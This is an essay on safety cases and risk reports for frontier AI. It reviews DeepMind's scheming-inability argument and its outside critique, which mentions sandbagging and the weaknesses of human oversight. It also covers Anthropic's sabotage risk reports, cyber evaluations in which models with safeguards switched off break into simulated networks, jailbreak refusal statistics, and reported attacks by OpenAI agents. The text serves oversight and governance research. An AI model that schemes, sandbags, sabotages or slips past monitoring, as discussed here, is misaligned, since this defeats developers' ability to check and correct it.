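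Requiring a safety case would demand less of a developer than requiring outside tests, because the developer could rely on its own evidence and would not have to hand over the model. A company that already writes safety cases for its own decisions would have little extra work. Still, Reynolds's worry applies to any condition that companies would have to meet only in Britain, and it would be most serious if officials could reject the safety case and block the release. The worry would be weaker if the United States or the European Union required the same document, since developers would then have to write it anyway.

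## What happened when developers tried, and whether the method can work

In 2025, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case for an actual frontier model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. They argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. This is an inability argument, like the one in the cyber template, so DeepMind did not have to show that the model's aims were good.

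### DeepMind's argument

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) describes DeepMind's argument as having two branches. The first is that a misaligned model would need two abilities to cause severe harm: stealth equal to that of the most skilled humans, and basic situational awareness, meaning some grasp of what it is and where it is running. The second is that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities, and DeepMind offers the model's results on proxy tasks as evidence.

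Let H mean that the model can cause severe harm by scheming, S that it has the stealth, and A that it has the awareness. The argument is then:

H → (S and A)

not S, or not A

Therefore, not H

The conclusion follows from the premises, so a critic has to dispute one of them. DeepMind needs to show only that the model lacks either stealth or situational awareness, so even if the tests underestimated its stealth, a lack of situational awareness would be enough. But this is true only if severe harm requires both abilities. If a model can do severe harm without much stealth, the conclusion depends entirely on the tests of situational awareness.

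### What the outside reviewers found

Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the safety case for three months. They had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified its top-level claim at the start and could comment on a draft near the end. They used Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0, and Bloomfield was a co-author of the review. To avoid groupthink, each reviewer first read the safety case alone. Two of them later took one branch of the case each, listed every reason its steps might fail, and criticised each other's work. The group set out to show that the system was unsafe, to counter the writers' wish to show that it was safe.

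Some of the faults were missing definitions. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so the reviewers set their own threshold: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. DeepMind had also limited the safety case to "internal deployment" without saying whether that meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. The difference matters because some of those employees maintain Android, Chrome and Search.

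The reviewers' main objection was to the first premise. DeepMind had reasoned that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill. Barrett and colleagues found no case studies or data to support this and offered two counter-examples, neither of which required stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows systems and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In August 2012, faulty code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million.

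The Knight Capital loss was below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold. The Knight Capital and CrowdStrike failures were also both accidents, while DeepMind's claim concerns deliberate harm, and a saboteur would at least have to make a destructive change look ordinary. Still, the first premise is in doubt, because CrowdStrike's faulty update got past the company's normal controls, and a model that wrote such an update on purpose might not need exceptional stealth to do the same.

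The reviewers assessed the second premise by asking whether DeepMind's test results were more likely if the claim was true than if it was false. They found moderate support for the narrow claim that the model does not reliably show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it lacks such stealth in actual use. They reached the same two conclusions about situational awareness. They did not assign numerical probabilities because these would have been highly subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped.

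They also wrote three "counter-cases", which are structured arguments against relying on the safety case:

- **The evaluations.** DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging, its tests of situational awareness were narrow, and its stealth tests were less independent than their number suggested.
- **Human oversight.** AI systems work faster than employees and produce more than people can realistically check, and many copies can fail in the same way. The people checking them also get tired or come to trust the machine too much.
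- **Testing only the product.** Safety-critical industries never treat tests of a finished product as sufficient, so DeepMind also needed evidence about its processes and organisation. Feakins and colleagues make a similar point.

Barrett and colleagues concluded that the safety case fell well short of the rigour that the high stakes required. They also praised DeepMind for stating its argument explicitly and releasing its tests. They could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on a release or meant it as research, and they judged it by the stricter standard for release decisions.

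The review is decent evidence for the method, even though the safety case did badly. Six outside reviewers working part-time found a premise that much of the argument depended on and explained what was wrong with it. They could do this only because DeepMind had written the argument down and published it. But one round of review took about four person-months, and a company in a hurry to release a model may not wait for it.

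### Why inability arguments expire

Even a sound inability argument holds only for a limited time. DeepMind's relied partly on the model lacking situational awareness, but Barrett and colleagues point out that this ability makes a product more useful, so developers are working to create it. They want a safety case of this kind to specify what observed behaviour would invalidate it.

Cyberattack is the clearest example of a safety argument ceasing to hold as models improve. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the AI Security Institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The institute then built harder simulations. According to its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), by 1 December two OpenAI models had beaten the hardest one in every completed run without human help. That network, Zero Energy, had stronger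 security and no deliberately planted way in. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, the quickest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing.

The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. In an earlier outside test, the security company Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model could exploit serious vulnerabilities in a range of targets but could not break into fully hardened ones. These are good reasons to doubt that the models could break into any company they targeted, but they only weakly support an inability argument, because the developer would have to show that potential victims are well defended. OpenAI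 had already conceded in August 2026 that it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the level in its safety framework for models that can attack hardened systems without human help.

The cyber template's central claim, that a model would not raise a non-expert to apprentice level, is therefore no longer credible for such a model without safeguards. A developer has to argue instead that its safeguards stop attackers from using the model's abilities, or that the model will not misuse them itself.

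The evidence about safeguards is real but incomplete. In its own tests of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, OpenAI found that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, ten attempts would succeed at least once about 59 per cent of the time:

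1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 0.59

This shows why a developer also needs evidence about monitoring and about how quickly it would stop an attacker who keeps trying. It is not an estimate of how often attackers succeed, because real attempts are not independent and OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky. Even with this added evidence, the developer's tests cover only the jailbreaks somebody has thought of.

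Evidence about a model's own behaviour has a similar gap. If a developer runs 10,000 tests and sees no serious misbehaviour, it can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. That still allows up to about 300 failures in a million uses. This bound holds only if the tests resemble real use and the model does not behave better when it recognises a test.

Anthropic ran into these difficulties in its first attempt at a safety case for misalignment. It had planned three largely independent arguments: that its model Claude Opus 4 was not capable of catastrophic sabotage, that it did not intend any, and that the company would catch it if it tried. Bowman (2025), in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, called the capability argument "pretty dubious" for simple forms of sabotage, because unmonitored models could already do considerable harm. He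 was fairly convinced that the model had no hidden malign intentions but could not rule out rare failures in unusual contexts. He also thought no leading developer had all the infrastructure needed to catch a model attempting sabotage. In Clymer and colleagues' terms, inability arguments were weakening before control and trustworthiness arguments were ready to replace them.

### OpenAI's guidelines for training

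In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding good results on the tasks it attempts. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be hard.

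The proposed process has several checks, according to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report on the guidelines. The training team's document covers how it trains the model to behave well, how it contains the model and how it monitors it. Another person writes a dissent report, looking for flaws in the argument and assessing the risk separately, and the training team must reply. The document then goes to senior leaders, including the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. Training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert in time. If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the safety case, the company must activate a plan to pause all affected runs.

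OpenAI's process resembles the one that Hilton and his co-authors proposed, which has a writer, a red team and a decision-maker. Their red team can send a draft back, while OpenAI's dissenter can only object. But several people can stop an OpenAI training run, whereas the paper has a single decision-maker. OpenAI also applies its process during training, which partly provides the early safety work that Feakins and colleagues want.

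Tomek Korbak, one of the paper's four authors, later worked at OpenAI. Jasmine Wang, who had led a team at the institute, co-led OpenAI's safety cases programme. Neither fact shows that the paper influenced the guidelines.

OpenAI fired Korbak and Wang, along with their colleague Mikita Balesni, in October 2026. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's safety committees, the three denied acting outside the mandates of their jobs and wrote that the firings had made former colleagues afraid to speak. This is their side of a dispute, but dissent reports are of little use if the employees writing them fear for their jobs.

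Executives can also ignore dissent. Two employees emailed warnings about security months before OpenAI's AI agents attacked other organisations, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead quickly so the models could be released on time. The new guidelines would at least entitle a formal dissenter to an answer. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before he resigned, blames the company's culture more than any missing rule, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026).

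### Will companies make good safety cases in time?

In January 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimated that if AI that outperforms top human experts arrived within four years, companies would have a less than 20 per cent chance of succeeding in making "high-assurance" safety cases. Such a case might require a company to show that its total risk of causing an existential catastrophe is below about 0.25 per cent.

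One reason is that a company would have to protect its models from the most determined operations of the most capable states, and Greenblatt thought no company was likely to manage that in four years. Another is that even if almost all the evidence turned out well, he might still put the chance that a model was scheming at around 3 per cent. The company would then need a further argument strong enough to cut the risk about twelvefold, to 0.25 per cent. Control might provide one, but he saw perhaps a 40 per cent chance that even a tenfold reduction would demand more than the company could bear.

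Greenblatt also expected companies to go ahead without a high-assurance safety case. A company that waited for one might have to pause for many years while its competitors continued. He did not think a relatively responsible company should always wait, since it could use its own powerful systems to reduce the dangers created by others.

OpenAI has since shown that a company will sometimes hold back. It scrapped a planned release, according to the Otago Daily Times article *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns*. It also paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models, which it said hurt its competitive position, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). But a temporary pause is a much smaller sacrifice than the one Greenblatt had in mind. OpenAI argues that a company acting alone can fall behind its competitors,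 and it wants developers to agree on thresholds beyond which each must show that its safeguards are adequate. Such an agreement would reduce the competitive disadvantage of requiring a demanding safety case, but it wouldn't make the case easier to write.

Greenblatt's forecast is a serious problem for anyone who expects safety cases to guarantee the safety of very powerful AI. It is less of a problem for the February 2025 paper's claim that they can help developers make decisions and keep their commitments, since a company can still use a failed safety case to find out what is missing. He agrees that safety cases for a 5 per cent risk are more achievable, but thinks ordinary risk analysis would provide most of the same benefit.

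### Safety cases or risk reports

Greenblatt also objects that someone whose task is to argue that a model is safe may stop looking for evidence that it is dangerous, especially if the company will release the model whatever they find. He would prefer companies to publish risk reports, which collect the important evidence on both sides, including incidents, broken commitments and employees' views. A risk report need not reach a conclusion about the level of risk. Independent experts would review it and comment on anything the company had removed.

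He considers the objection that this is too lenient on developers, who should have to prove safety themselves. He agrees that they should, but expects companies to respond with bad safety cases and doubts that outsiders pointing this out would lead to strong action.

A red team or a dissent report partly addresses the worry about bias, and the reviewers of DeepMind's safety case showed how much such critics can find. But critics may never learn what a test that nobody ran would have revealed. One reader of Greenblatt's proposal doubted that the document's name would matter much, because a company that wants to play down extreme dangers can do so in a risk report too. Greenblatt concedes that the pressure would remain.

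Anthropic's experience suggests that the two formats are closer than the argument implies. Anthropic called its 2025 document a risk report because, Bowman explained, "safety case" implies a rigour that AI safety had not reached. Yet *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) still argued that the risk was "very low, but not fully negligible". It examined nine routes to catastrophe and argued that the risk from each was low. An internal team with the same information wrote a critique, and METR, an independent evaluator, wrote another. Both disagreed on details but accepted the conclusion.

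The work took about six months and required information from hundreds of people. It uncovered a file-permissions problem that nobody had been tracking and that mattered to two or three of the nine routes. So writers arguing for safety did find evidence of danger, at least in a company that wanted to find it.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, looks even more like a safety case. Its section on misalignment has eight numbered claims, a core argument and a list of limitations. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July 2026. But in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They agreed that the risk was low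 mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of safeguards or alignment training.

Jurkovic and colleagues call their review relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. METR had much more access when it studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agrees that catastrophic risk had been low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The public cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, because it could help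 competitors.

Risk reports have thus let outsiders judge a conclusion plausible but its support inadequate, and a good red team would make the same distinction when reviewing a safety case. The remaining difference is that a company can publish criticism of its risk report and carry on, whereas a company with an inadequately supported safety case has failed to show that its system is safe and should stop if it follows its own process. This makes safety cases more valuable when someone will enforce the result, but without enforcement companies will be more tempted to fudge them.

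Specialists disagree about how much priority safety cases deserve. One writer emailed researchers working on them and combined the replies with published statements by others. The writer quoted only Joshua Clymer and one anonymous expert from the emails, so the exercise shows the range of opinion but not how common each view is. The anonymous expert thought safety cases would have a strong positive influence and should probably be a major focus of AI governance. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research thought people gave them far more attention than their prospects deserved.

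Clymer led the 2024 paper that catalogued safety case arguments, but he prefers risk reports in the near term because they take less work and restrict development less. He thinks companies could already give high assurance against some kinds of misuse, but won't be able to do so against extinction-level threats from vastly superhuman AI for at least five years. He expects most of the value of safety cases to come from clearer thinking by researchers, and a company could gain that even if no outsider read the document. The anonymous expert wants developers to have to justify their releases because developers are keen to deploy systems that may be unsafe. That requires someone outside the company to read the safety case and be able to act on it.
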